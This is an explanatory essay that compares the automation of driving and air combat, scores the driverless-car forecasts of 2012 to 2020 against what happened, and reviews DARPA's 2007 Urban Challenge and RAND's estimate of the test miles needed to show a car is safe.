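# Why driverless cars took longer than predicted, and whether air combat is easier to automate

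## What is being compared: driving, dogfighting and the whole job of air combat

A driverless car operates on public roads with no human in the vehicle responsible for driving, though remote staff may still advise it. In the mid-2010s, nearly every large carmaker and technology company predicted that such cars would be widespread by 2020, as the transport engineer Steven Shladover recalled in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*. They arrived later, and city by city. In September 2026, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, Waymo, was serving 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

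The automation of air combat followed a different timetable. In August 2020, a program built in less than a year beat an experienced US Air Force pilot in a simulated dogfight, which is close-range combat between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. DARPA (2020), the US Defense Department's research agency, organised the contest.

The contrast looks odd because most teenagers can learn to drive, so one might have expected driving to be automated first. The defence scholar Caitlin Lee, the F-16 pilot Jesse Breau and the computer scientist Keeley Erhardt note in Aerospace America, an aerospace engineering magazine, that training a fighter pilot takes years and costs millions of dollars. The size of the two tasks partly explains the contrast. A driverless taxi has to complete whole trips through whatever traffic it meets, while the simulated fight covered only the minutes in which two aircraft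 manoeuvre to shoot at each other.

### The four jobs of an autonomous vehicle

Any system that replaces a vehicle's operator has to perceive its surroundings, predict what others nearby will do, plan its own movements, and control the vehicle to carry them out. When a driverless car comes up behind a bus at a stop, its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) have to pick out the bus, the lane marking, an oncoming van and perhaps the legs of a pedestrian in front of the bus. The software then predicts that the bus may pull out, or that someone may step into the road. It chooses between waiting and passing slowly with a wide gap, then steers and brakes accordingly.

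The car industry takes its vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that this association of engineers first issued in 2014. SAE International divides the real-time part of driving into six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and gestures. The last subtask means that driving partly involves communicating with other people. The list does not include prediction as a separate subtask, although Shladover counts anticipating other road users among the basic difficulties that developers ran into. It also leaves out decisions about whether, when and where to travel.

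A dogfighting program has the same four jobs: it must perceive where the opponent is and which way it is pointing, predict how it will turn, plan a turn of its own that trades speed or height for a firing position, and work the controls within the limits of the airframe. In the 2020 contest, though, the programs did not have to perceive anything, because the simulator gave them exact data on every aircraft's position, speed and direction. When DARPA later put such programs in a real jet, they received similar but noisier data over a link between the two aircraft, the agency's programme manager told The War Zone, a defence news site. No enemy would provide such a link. The dogfight results are therefore evidence about predicting, planning and controlling, but only weak evidence about perceiving, which is the first difficulty on Shladover's list for driving.

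### Levels of automation and the operating domain

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, according to how the system and the human divide the work.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may brake in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and takes over when necessary |
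| 3 | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving, within set conditions, and stops safely if it cannot go on | Nothing |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a typical human driver could | Nothing |

People commonly call Level 2 systems driver assistance, although the standard gives that name to Level 1. The human's role changes most between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must resume driving on request. A Level 4 system that fails, or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, must bring the car to a stable stop without relying on anyone to take over.

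Level 4 vehicles can still receive human help. In remote assistance, staff give a vehicle advice or permission when it cannot resolve a situation on its own, while the system keeps driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. If the remote person steers or brakes, the SAE standard classes this as remote driving, which is not driving automation.

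An automation level means little without the system's operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, weather and speeds its makers designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away and may use no other roads. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because physical barriers keep everything else off their course. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder task than those shuttles, despite its lower level.

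The domain of a working taxi service can have gaps. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it was still testing cars at the terminals of Love Field airport and had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Manufacturers restrict domains because of technical limits, but also for business reasons, such as expected revenue or their appetite for risk.

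### What "self-driving" meant

The popular term "self-driving" does not specify a level of automation or an operating domain. SAE International advises against using it because some people take it to mean that no driver is present, others that no user is performing the driving task, and others that a system is performing any part of that task. A forecast of self-driving cars by 2020 could therefore mean cars with no driver present, or cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the vehicle ahead and was already in use when the forecast was made.

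Even the strict reading does not specify where the car can go. A promise of cars that drive themselves almost anywhere comes close to Level 5. A Level 5 car may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm, as a sensible person would, but it cannot be limited to chosen cities. Waymo's cars are Level 4, as Božović classifies them in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...* (2026).

A level records the manufacturer's design intention, and no test can establish it conclusively. A prototype with a test driver watching over it therefore counts as Level 4 if its makers intend the finished product to work without one. A company could truthfully announce Level 4 cars on public roads years before it let a passenger ride in one alone. Both the standard and Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, apply levels to features rather than whole cars, so the same car might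 offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park.

Product names added to the confusion. Tesla sold a feature called "Full Self-Driving" that needed constant human supervision when Shladover wrote. Waymo, which began as Google's "self-driving car project", announced that it would stop using the term "self-driving". To score the old forecasts fairly, one has to establish who was to be responsible for the driving, in what domain, and whether the forecaster meant a public service or a prototype.

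### Three tasks inside "air combat"

"Air combat" is an equally loose term. The smallest task it covers is the one-on-one dogfight. *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (DARPA, 2019) explains that the agency chose dogfighting as a test problem because it has a clearly defined objective and a measurable outcome, and because the dynamics of the aircraft limit what either side can do. DARPA did not list military importance among its reasons, and it expected dogfights to be rare in future wars. It observed that air forces teach dogfighting to new pilots, soon after taking off, navigating and landing, because it is a hard test of performance and trust. The chief test pilot at the school that flew DARPA's jet said in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that seeing the project only as an aircraft that can dogfight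 "misses the point".

In beyond-visual-range combat, each side finds its targets with radar and other sensors and attacks them with guided missiles, often with many aircraft involved. A program has only partial information about the enemy, and some of it may be false because of deliberate deception. DARPA, which sponsored the dogfights, also has a programme on this kind of combat. The programme's page, *AIR*, lists what earlier research had avoided: fully integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions, uncertain knowledge of the enemy and of one's own side, and deception. In July 2026 an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 with a pilot aboard to monitor it, but flights with several aircraft were still to come. James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said in the announcement by DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how well such agents perform, and how far one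 can trust them, in the confusion of modern war.

On a full mission, from take-off to landing, the aircraft has to reach the right area, find other aircraft and tell friend from foe, work with its own side, decide whether to attack, and get home. Parts of this are easier to automate than a dogfight. The US Army's Gray Eagle drone takes off and lands automatically, and Aerospace America notes that it does so using behaviour programmed in advance, without AI. Other parts look harder to automate. *The Future of Air Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, describes how the work of pilots in advanced aircraft has been shifting from flying the plane to making the best use of its sensors and weapons together with those of other forces. A dogfighting program mostly automates the flying, which is a shrinking part of the job.

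The US Air Force wants uncrewed jets for this wider job. These collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are meant to fly with crewed fighters and take direction from their crews. Lee, Breau and Erhardt expect that a drone carrying air-to-air missiles will still need a person to approve each missile release. It is therefore fairer to compare a driverless taxi trip with the full mission than with a dogfight, which is closer to one demanding stretch of driving on a track the engineers know well.

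### Closed worlds, open worlds and three senses of "simpler"

A problem is closed-world if all the relevant objects, rules and outcomes can be listed in advance, as in chess and Go, and open-world if they can't. *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), a DARPA announcement published by ASDNews, contrasted such games, at which AI already surpassed the best human players, with the surprise moves, shifting weather and unfamiliar terrain that troops face.

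Driving and air combat each include both closed and open tasks. An airport shuttle behind barriers works in a nearly closed world, whereas a city taxi may meet a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The simulated dogfight was closed because it involved two aircraft of known type and known physics. Air combat becomes open when the enemy has decoys, an unfamiliar missile and an unknown number of aircraft. Ryan Hefron, who managed DARPA's dogfighting programme, illustrated the difference to The War Zone with an early self-driving vehicle that might perform well on a closed test track and then fail in downtown San Francisco. The boundary between open and closed is not sharp. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office in charge of the programme, spoke in 2021 of "open- versus closed-worldliness" as a rough, qualitative guide to which tasks suit the human and which the computer, according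 to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

"Simpler" needs the same care, since people who call air combat simpler than driving may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean that the task is easier to learn in simulation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The method works best where a simulator can reproduce the task faithfully and score each attempt clearly, and a dogfight between two known aircraft comes close to that. Eight teams entered the 2020 contest, including a firm of four people. A program that succeeds in a simulator still faces the simulation gap, the loss of performance when it moves to the real world. Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force's test pilot school, said that the live flights had revealed many differences from the simulations.

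They may mean instead that the system needs less reliability before anyone can use it. That depends more on who a failure harms than on how complex the task is. When a driver-assistance system misses a hazard, the driver can still catch it. A driverless car has no such backup, so Shladover argues that it needs much higher levels of safety assurance, and that society must first decide "how safe is safe enough". An air force might accept a cheap uncrewed jet that loses some of its fights, but it would be far less tolerant of one that sometimes fired on its own side.

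Or they may mean that there are fewer kinds of situation to handle. Driving has a long tail of situations, such as the empty bag and the gesturing police officer, that are each rare but together common enough to decide whether a system is safe. A duel between two aircraft in open sky seems to involve far fewer such surprises, though each situation that does arise may be harder to handle well.

A task can be simple in one of these senses and hard in another. An airport shuttle encounters few kinds of situations, but it has to be extremely reliable because it carries passengers. A program can learn to outfly a simulated opponent within months and still have no way to keep a real one in sight.

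Experts disagree about whether air combat is easier to automate than driving, and how much a win in a dogfight proves. One source told The War Zone that a system able to dogfight autonomously could do "pretty much anything else". *The Case for Killer Robots*, a 2020 commentary, described a victory over a human in a simulated, closed-world contest as unimpressive.

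## What was predicted for driverless cars between 2012 and 2020, and what happened

On 25 September 2012 California's governor, Jerry Brown, arrived at Google's headquarters in a driverless Toyota Prius to sign a law allowing companies to test such cars on the state's roads. Google's fleet had by then driven itself more than 300,000 miles in California, as Chea reported in *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012). At the ceremony Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said one could "count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology. The Mountain View Voice (2012) printed the remark in its report of the signing, though later accounts sometimes date it to 2014.

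Reports of Brin's promise differed. Consumer Watchdog's *Jerry Brown Signs Driverless Car Bill* presented the same remark as a forecast of when the technology would be widely available, which is a much stronger claim. Brin had described stages in which a broad group of Google employees would try the cars within a year and the general public would get them "several years after that". On the loosest reading of "experience", Brown's ride just before the remark had already fulfilled the forecast. But Claims Journal's *California Governor Gives Green Light to Driverless Cars* (2012) reported that an engineer, Chris Urmson, sat in the driver's seat throughout the ride.

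### The forecasts and their outcomes

A forecast counts as met here if, by the end of the predicted year, the public could use what the forecaster had described. A car can qualify if it receives remote advice, but not if a test driver is on board. Honda promised only a Level 3 car, so a Level 3 car is enough to meet its forecast.

| Forecaster and year | Claim | Deadline | At the deadline | Position in 2026 |
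|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | People able to experience driverless cars | 2017 | Missed | Came true about three years late |
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His son, then 11, will not need a driving licence | About 2020 | Missed | True only for people who stay inside a service area |
| Wang Jin, Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Missed | Baidu's driverless cars work as taxis |
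| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed | Unmet without a supervising driver |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Missed | Unmet |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Private car ownership all but over | 2025 | Missed | Unmet |
| Business Insider, 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | Missed, if they must be driverless | Waymo has a few thousand |
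| Ford, 2016 | Robotaxis without steering wheels | 2021 | Missed | Ford gave up in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2017 | Owners can sleep in a moving Tesla | 2019 | Missed | Unmet in mid-2026 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Missed | Came about three years late, then closed |
| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | Missed by three months | Met in March 2021 |
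| McKinsey, 2017 | Level 4 vehicles, in limited areas | 2022 | Met | Met |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis, enough for a million rides a day | About 2022 | Missed | Far short on both counts |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | A million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed, with none | Far short |

Only one of the fourteen came true on time. That is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because people who compile old predictions tend to pick the embarrassing ones. Much of the list comes from a 2021 Gizmodo review that set out to show how wrong the industry had been, though it gave credit to Honda and the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey had written that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear in particular places and uses within five years, and that validating them might take years because they had to encounter so many uncommon situations. Crooked Timber's *Driving across the uncanny valley* (2020)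 noted that by February 2020 Waymo claimed to be running commercial driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix.

Business Insider's forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 is hard to judge because the site said that not all of them would be fully autonomous, so cars with driver assistance might count. The site also forecast that a car able to handle every situation on the road without help would debut in 2019, which did not happen. If all 10 million cars had to be driverless, the forecast was too high by a factor of thousands. Bloomberg's city-by-city estimate of Waymo's fleet, reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), adds up to a little over 3,600 cars, six years after the deadline.

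By the same estimate, Waymo also missed its own plan. In March 2018 it announced an order of up to 20,000 Jaguars, which it expected to have within a few years. By May 2025 it had 1,500 cars of that model, was preparing 2,000 more and had stopped taking deliveries from Jaguar. In September 2026 its cars completed about 51,000 rides a day in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). More than half the fleet works in that state, so the company's total is still far below a million rides a day.

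Musk's forecasts are unusual because he kept making them after earlier ones had failed. In response to his promise of a million robotaxis, the roboticist Rodney Brooks correctly predicted that there would be none on 31 December 2020. Brooks counted only Tesla taxis with no safety driver that carried paying passengers to destinations of their choice, on ordinary streets among human drivers. Tesla did not start a taxi service until 2025, when it launched one in Austin with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat.

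### The retreat of 2018 to 2022

By 2018 the heads of Waymo, General Motors, Ford and the start-up Aurora had begun to say in public that driverless services would arrive gradually and in tightly restricted places, as Shladover recalled in Scientific American. In 2019 Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," a remark quoted that November in Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, had just narrowed the promise for 2021 to a car that would work in only part of a city, would have a limited top speed and would not be for sale.

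Other companies sold their driverless-car projects or stopped funding them. Uber, whose business plan had relied on replacing its drivers, sold its research division to Aurora in 2020, and Lyft had sold its own to Toyota by 2021. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, which closed, and both carmakers shifted their focus from Level 4 automation to Levels 2 and 3. According to The Conversation, venture capitalists had invested more than 100 billion dollars in autonomous vehicles by 2021.

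The companies were giving up just as the first services opened. California approved driverless taxis in San Francisco in June 2022, four months before Argo AI closed. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran one such service until late 2023, when it suspended the service after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. General Motors disbanded Cruise in December 2024. In 2019 Ford had reduced its promise to a slow taxi confined to part of a city, which was close to what Waymo was already attempting in Phoenix. Zimmer also became too pessimistic. In 2022 he said the technology would not replace drivers for at least a decade, but four years later Waymo was giving about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone.

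### How the sceptics did

Shladover was the best known of the engineers who warned against the hype at the time. In June 2016 he wrote, in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075. He said they could certainly come sooner, "but not by much." He argued that proving driving software safe would require breakthroughs in methods, and that ordinary acceptance testing would take hundreds of millions of miles, if not billions. He had earlier said "after 2040", but changed the date partly because people kept quoting him as saying "in 2040".

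He correctly expected Level 4 within the decade but was wrong about where it would come first. He expected it mostly in private cars on mapped stretches of freeway in fair weather, along with driverless shuttles in pedestrian zones and cars that parked themselves in special garages. For towns where pedestrians might run into the road, he joked that we should probably walk or take the subway. Driverless cars instead became established as taxis on city streets, and they have had trouble on freeways. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 and stayed off them for more than two months.

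Shladover made a similar mistake about five years later, when he reported a growing consensus among developers. For the 2020s he expected some automated long-haul trucking on quiet rural highways and some local package delivery. Taxis "could become available on a limited basis as well", but he thought dense cities were the hardest setting. Driverless taxis then spread from city to city while driverless trucks remained rare, though his reasoning was sensible. He had noted that a fleet can earn money all day and call on remote staff, and he may have given this advantage too little weight. He was right that taxis would not reach national scale quickly.

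Brooks's predictions are easier to score because he meant them to be scored. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than". He predicted that a driverless taxi service with fixed stops and restricted hours would not come to a major American city before 2021, and that a more extensive service would not reach ten cities before 2025 or fifty of the hundred largest before 2028. Driverless delivery vehicles and self-parking garages would not come before 2023. None of these arrived early. Waymo had five cities at the end of 2025. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks scored the fifty-city forecast as correct eighteen months early, because Waymo would have had to increase its number of cities about fivefold in 2027 to reach fifty in time.

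A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event happens before the given date, so a sufficiently pessimistic forecaster will rarely be wrong. Brooks has still done badly on two forecasts. He predicted that a taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would arrive no earlier than 2032. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* repeats his concession from the previous year that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He also predicted that by 2031 a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a substantial area to make room for driverless cars. He now thinks that forecast is in grave danger, because no city, except perhaps Singapore, has considered the idea. He overestimated both how much help driverless cars would need from cities and how willing cities would be to provide it.

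Sceptics also concluded too early that they had been right. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) suggested that the removal of robotaxis from the streets had "ultimately validated" the doubters, and quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might come soon. But the authorities had ordered only Cruise's robotaxis off the streets. Waymo's kept running, and no AI winter followed.

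At the start of 2025 Brooks wrote that if Waymo did not succeed within two years, the large-scale use of taxis with remote help would be dead for a decade or two. By success he meant taking enough business from human drivers, with profit in sight, to raise money for expansion to all large American cities (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger). Waymo has since expanded from three cities to 14. It is harder to tell whether profit is in sight, because its cars had no passenger for almost 48 per cent of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter of 2026.

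### How the definition changes the score

Brooks does not accept that the 2032 forecast failed. His scorecard has a category called "hemming and hawing" for developments that resemble what he said would take longer but fall short of what companies had promised. He puts Waymo's taxis in it because people advise them remotely. He judges the industry's forecasts just as strictly. He keeps a list of twenty made by executives, mostly around 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by January 2026, and he counts none as met.

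The table shows what happens to four forecasts as the definition changes.

| Forecast | Drives anywhere a person can | Mapped areas, no remote help | Mapped areas, remote help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin: by 2017 | Unmet | Unmet | About three years late |
| General Motors: in 2019 | Unmet | Unmet | About three years late |
| McKinsey: by 2022 | Unmet | Unmet | Met |
| Brooks: free choice of stops, not before 2032 | Still standing | Still standing | Wrong by eight years |

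The last column seems the fairest for most of these forecasts. McKinsey wrote of limited areas, and General Motors planned a service in particular cities. The last column also fits the SAE standard, although Brooks maintains that cars relying on remote help fall short of Level 4. The first column is closer to what Musk and Zimmer said, because a car that drives its owner from coast to coast, or ends private car ownership, has to work nearly everywhere.

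Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the companies did not publish how often their cars needed remote help, but that people believed it was once every few miles. Hubbard's figures from California's regulator suggest that it is much rarer. Waymo recorded 161,824 stops for remote assistance there in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. That count may leave out advice that cars received without stopping, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Even so, when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars' requests for confirmation piled up faster than staff could answer them, leaving cars at a standstill.

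Brooks does not judge his forecasts quite consistently. In 2026 he decided to count services with remote operators when judging his fifty-city forecast, since the world had "changed out from under" him, and the forecast was still right. If he applied the same rule to his 2032 forecast, he would have to mark it wrong. His best remaining defence is the narrower complaint, based on dozens of Waymo rides, that the car chooses where to pick him up and rarely stops right at his house.

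### What researchers expected, and the case of trucks

In May and June 2016, near the height of the optimism, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21 per cent) replied, most of whom worked in universities. The survey asked some of them when it would become feasible to automate particular jobs, meaning that machines could be built to do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers".

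The combined forecast was an even chance that truck driving could be automated by 2027. Grace and colleagues calculated this date by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Researchers educated in Asia and North America gave dates for trucks less than half a year apart, though on many other questions those educated in Asia expected results far sooner. Researchers educated in Europe gave a date for trucks about three years later.

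In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the long-range forecast depended on how the question was asked. Some researchers were asked for the year by which the job had a given chance of being automatable. Their median answers were five years for a 10 per cent chance, ten for 50 per cent and twenty for 90 per cent. Others were asked for the chance by a given year, and their median answers were 50 per cent at ten years but only 75 per cent at twenty. The second group therefore thought a long delay more likely, though both gave the same chance for 2026.

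The even-odds date is now a year away. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's autonomous trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, and that the freight carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system. The company that builds the trucks was aiming to produce them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Aurora's rival Kodiak was still preparing to begin driverless long-haul service by the end of the year, and said its safety case was 93 per cent complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

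California had just begun to let either company test there. It issued its first permits in August, days after the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). In October, *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45* (Herger, 2026) still called driverless trucks on public roads "a rarity".

This doesn't refute the researchers' forecast, because they were predicting what would be feasible, not how many trucks would be on the road, and they gave only even odds. Aurora's trucks are good evidence that a machine can drive freight along chosen highways, but much weaker evidence that one can do a truck driver's whole job better and more cheaply, which was the standard in the survey question. The remaining doubt about the forecast is mostly about cost and routes beyond those highways.

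### Whether the forecasters' interests explain the errors

The boldest forecasts came from people who stood to gain if others believed them. Musk told buyers in 2019 that it would be "financially insane" to choose any car but a Tesla because Teslas would soon drive themselves, and Tesla later charged 15,000 dollars for the software option. Lyft and Uber would no longer have to pay drivers if cars could drive themselves. Start-ups needed investors, and several companies avoided mentioning for years that remote staff helped their cars, because appearing fully autonomous helped them raise money.

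Carmakers had a more defensive motive for announcing driverless cars, which was to avoid looking outdated. Max Warburton, an analyst at Bernstein Research, wrote in 2019 that people had told carmakers' leaders "day in and day out" that they were dinosaurs about to be disrupted, until it wore them down. Journalists, as Shladover pointed out, preferred the most optimistic dates because they made better stories, and marketing departments worded their material loosely enough to allow those dates.

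Commercial interest does not fully explain the wrong predictions, because some people without a stake were wrong too. The Crooked Timber post, whose writer had no evident connection with the industry, admitted in 2020 that its predictions had been wrong, and blamed the delay that followed Uber's fatal crash in 2018. Honda had cars to sell, but it promised something modest and missed its date by only three months. McKinsey sold advice to the companies that were overpromising, and still got it right. The sceptics had interests as well. Brooks's company makes warehouse robots that work without remote operators, and he draws the contrast with Waymo himself.

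The machine-learning researchers provide a better test because they gave probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes answers from 2016 on when autonomous vehicles would drive better than people. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance within five years, at a time when executives were announcing products for 2020 and 2021. Only 23 people answered, and their estimates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so the median is weak evidence. Still, the typical respondent thought the industry would probably miss its timetable. This suggests that self-interest explains much of the confidence of the public forecasts, and the enormous fleets they predicted, but not every mistaken date.

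The rest of the error probably came from misreading early progress. Nick Rogers, then head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, thought the industry could get 80 per cent of the way to a self-driving car very quickly, but that the remainder would take much longer. Outsiders who saw the early progress could not tell how long the rest would take, and developers knew little more. Ziv Binyamini, whose company sells tools for validating autonomous vehicles, said in 2019 that the firms he dealt with "don't know when they're done".

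## The 2007 Urban Challenge: what a successful demonstration did not prove

Well before 2019, developers had run into the problem of not knowing when a driving system is finished. In November 2007, six robot cars completed a DARPA race of about 60 miles through mock city traffic. Within months, the winning team wrote that nobody knew how to verify such a car.

### From the desert to a disused air base

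DARPA started its races because Congress wanted a third of the US military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, as Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009) recount in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*. In March 2004, DARPA offered a million dollars to the vehicle that could drive itself fastest over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best one drove 7.4 miles. When DARPA repeated the race in October 2005, five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Nothing else moved on the desert course, so the vehicles never had to predict what anyone would do.

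The Urban Challenge added traffic. After visiting the teams and holding eight days of trials at the site, a former air base in Victorville, California, DARPA let 11 of the 89 applicants into the final. With nobody inside and no remote control, each vehicle had to merge, overtake, park and take its turn at four-way stops while obeying California's traffic rules. Speeds went up to 30 miles an hour. The teams received a digital map of the roads two days before the race and their checkpoints five minutes before the start. Thirty cars with professional drivers joined the robots on the course. A chase car followed each robot, and its driver could pause the robot by radio or shut off its engine.

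Almost half the robots were out of the race by mid-morning. Officials stopped one just before it would have driven into a building, and another pulled off the road into a carport. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) report in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that six finished, three of them without human intervention. Their own car, a Chevrolet Tahoe called Boss, won in 4 hours and 10 minutes. Carnegie Mellon University built it with General Motors and other companies. Stanford's new car, Junior, came second, 19 minutes behind.

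Urmson and colleagues count one collision between robots. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reports two, along with five close calls, based on the race webcast and the vehicles' logs. In the crash it covers in most detail, Cornell's car, Skynet, had lingered in an intersection, partly because its software registered obstacles that did not exist. MIT's car, Talos, drove around it. Talos's software could not reliably distinguish slow movement from sensor noise, so it treated anything slower than 3 metres per second as stationary. Skynet moved forward at half that speed as Talos cut in, and the two cars collided.

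This weakness in Talos came from an earlier fix. Its software had once tried to recognise vehicles, but during a test it briefly lost track of one at a junction, treated it as a new arrival when it reappeared, and drove out of turn. The MIT team then changed the software to sort objects only into moving and static ones, which worked well until a car that looked parked began to move.

### What the course left out

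The race had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and the weather was fine. Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues (2008) admitted in their paper *Junior* that their car could not handle traffic lights and that they had never tested it with cyclists or pedestrians. The human drivers were professionals who knew they were sharing the road with robots, and Scientific American noted before the race that the robots would be spared "unpredictable cabbies". Even the professionals found the robots unnerving. They could not make eye contact, so they watched the front wheels for a sign of what each car would do next.

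The omissions made the task much easier. Urmson, Boss's technical director, told Washington Technology (2008) for *Pedal to the metal* that a car can go only where its wheels point, whereas a person on foot can go anywhere. Traffic lights were difficult because their layout varies between intersections. In dense traffic, drivers also negotiate with looks and gestures. The article estimated that fully autonomous vehicles were probably at least a decade away, which was more cautious than many later estimates by executives.

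DARPA also paused the robots when traffic jammed, sparing them some of the hardest moments. Junior spent 78 minutes of its race paused. Montemerlo and colleagues pointed out that no one could pause the robots on a real street, and that it was unclear whether any of them "would have acted sensibly in lasting traffic congestion".

### From the race to Google

Google had sponsored Junior, and in 2009 it began its own driverless-car project under Sebastian Thrun, one of Junior's creators. Michael Montemerlo, Dmitri Dolgov and Anthony Levandowski joined him from the Junior team, and Urmson joined from the Boss team. Other members of the Boss team later helped found companies that competed with Google. Bryan Salesky co-founded Argo AI, and Drew Bagnell started Aurora with Urmson and another partner.

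The engineers brought their methods with them to Google. Boss and Junior each had a spinning 64-beam lidar on the roof and used a map prepared in advance, and both located themselves on it by scanning road markings with lasers. Junior's team spent three hours correcting DARPA's map by hand and added about 400 points to it. Google's cars also combined roof lidar with detailed maps, an approach that suits a service that opens one city at a time.

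Urmson and colleagues also proposed what is now called remote assistance. Boss's elaborate routines for freeing itself when stuck were slow. They estimated that if the car could have asked a person for help, it might have done so three times during the race and finished about 15 minutes sooner. That is roughly one request every 18 miles, far more often than Waymo's cars now stop for help on California's much harder roads.

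### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Boss's team had tested the car in more than 250 scenarios and over 3,000 kilometres of autonomous driving. They still called verification "an unsolved problem", because engineers can easily build a car that passes a known set of tests but fails in a more varied world. Driving on the road without incident is better evidence of safety, but an unsafe car can also do that if the drive is short.

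Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, worked out how long the drive has to be. In *Driving to Safety* (2016) they start with a car whose chance of failing in any given mile is F. Its chance of getting through one mile safely is 1 − F, and its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times:

(1 − F)ⁿ

To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than F, testers need a drive so long that a car with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a failure. For any confidence level C, this means:

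(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F). When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so the formula becomes:

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

Junior, Stanford's car, drove 56 miles without hitting anything. When a car covers a distance without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 divided by that distance. Junior's race therefore supports only the claim that it would crash less than once every 19 miles. Junior may have been far safer than that, but the race was too short to show it. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles.

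Deaths are much rarer. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, that the test miles resemble those the car will drive in service, and that nobody dies during the test. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. If the software changes, the earlier miles may no longer count.

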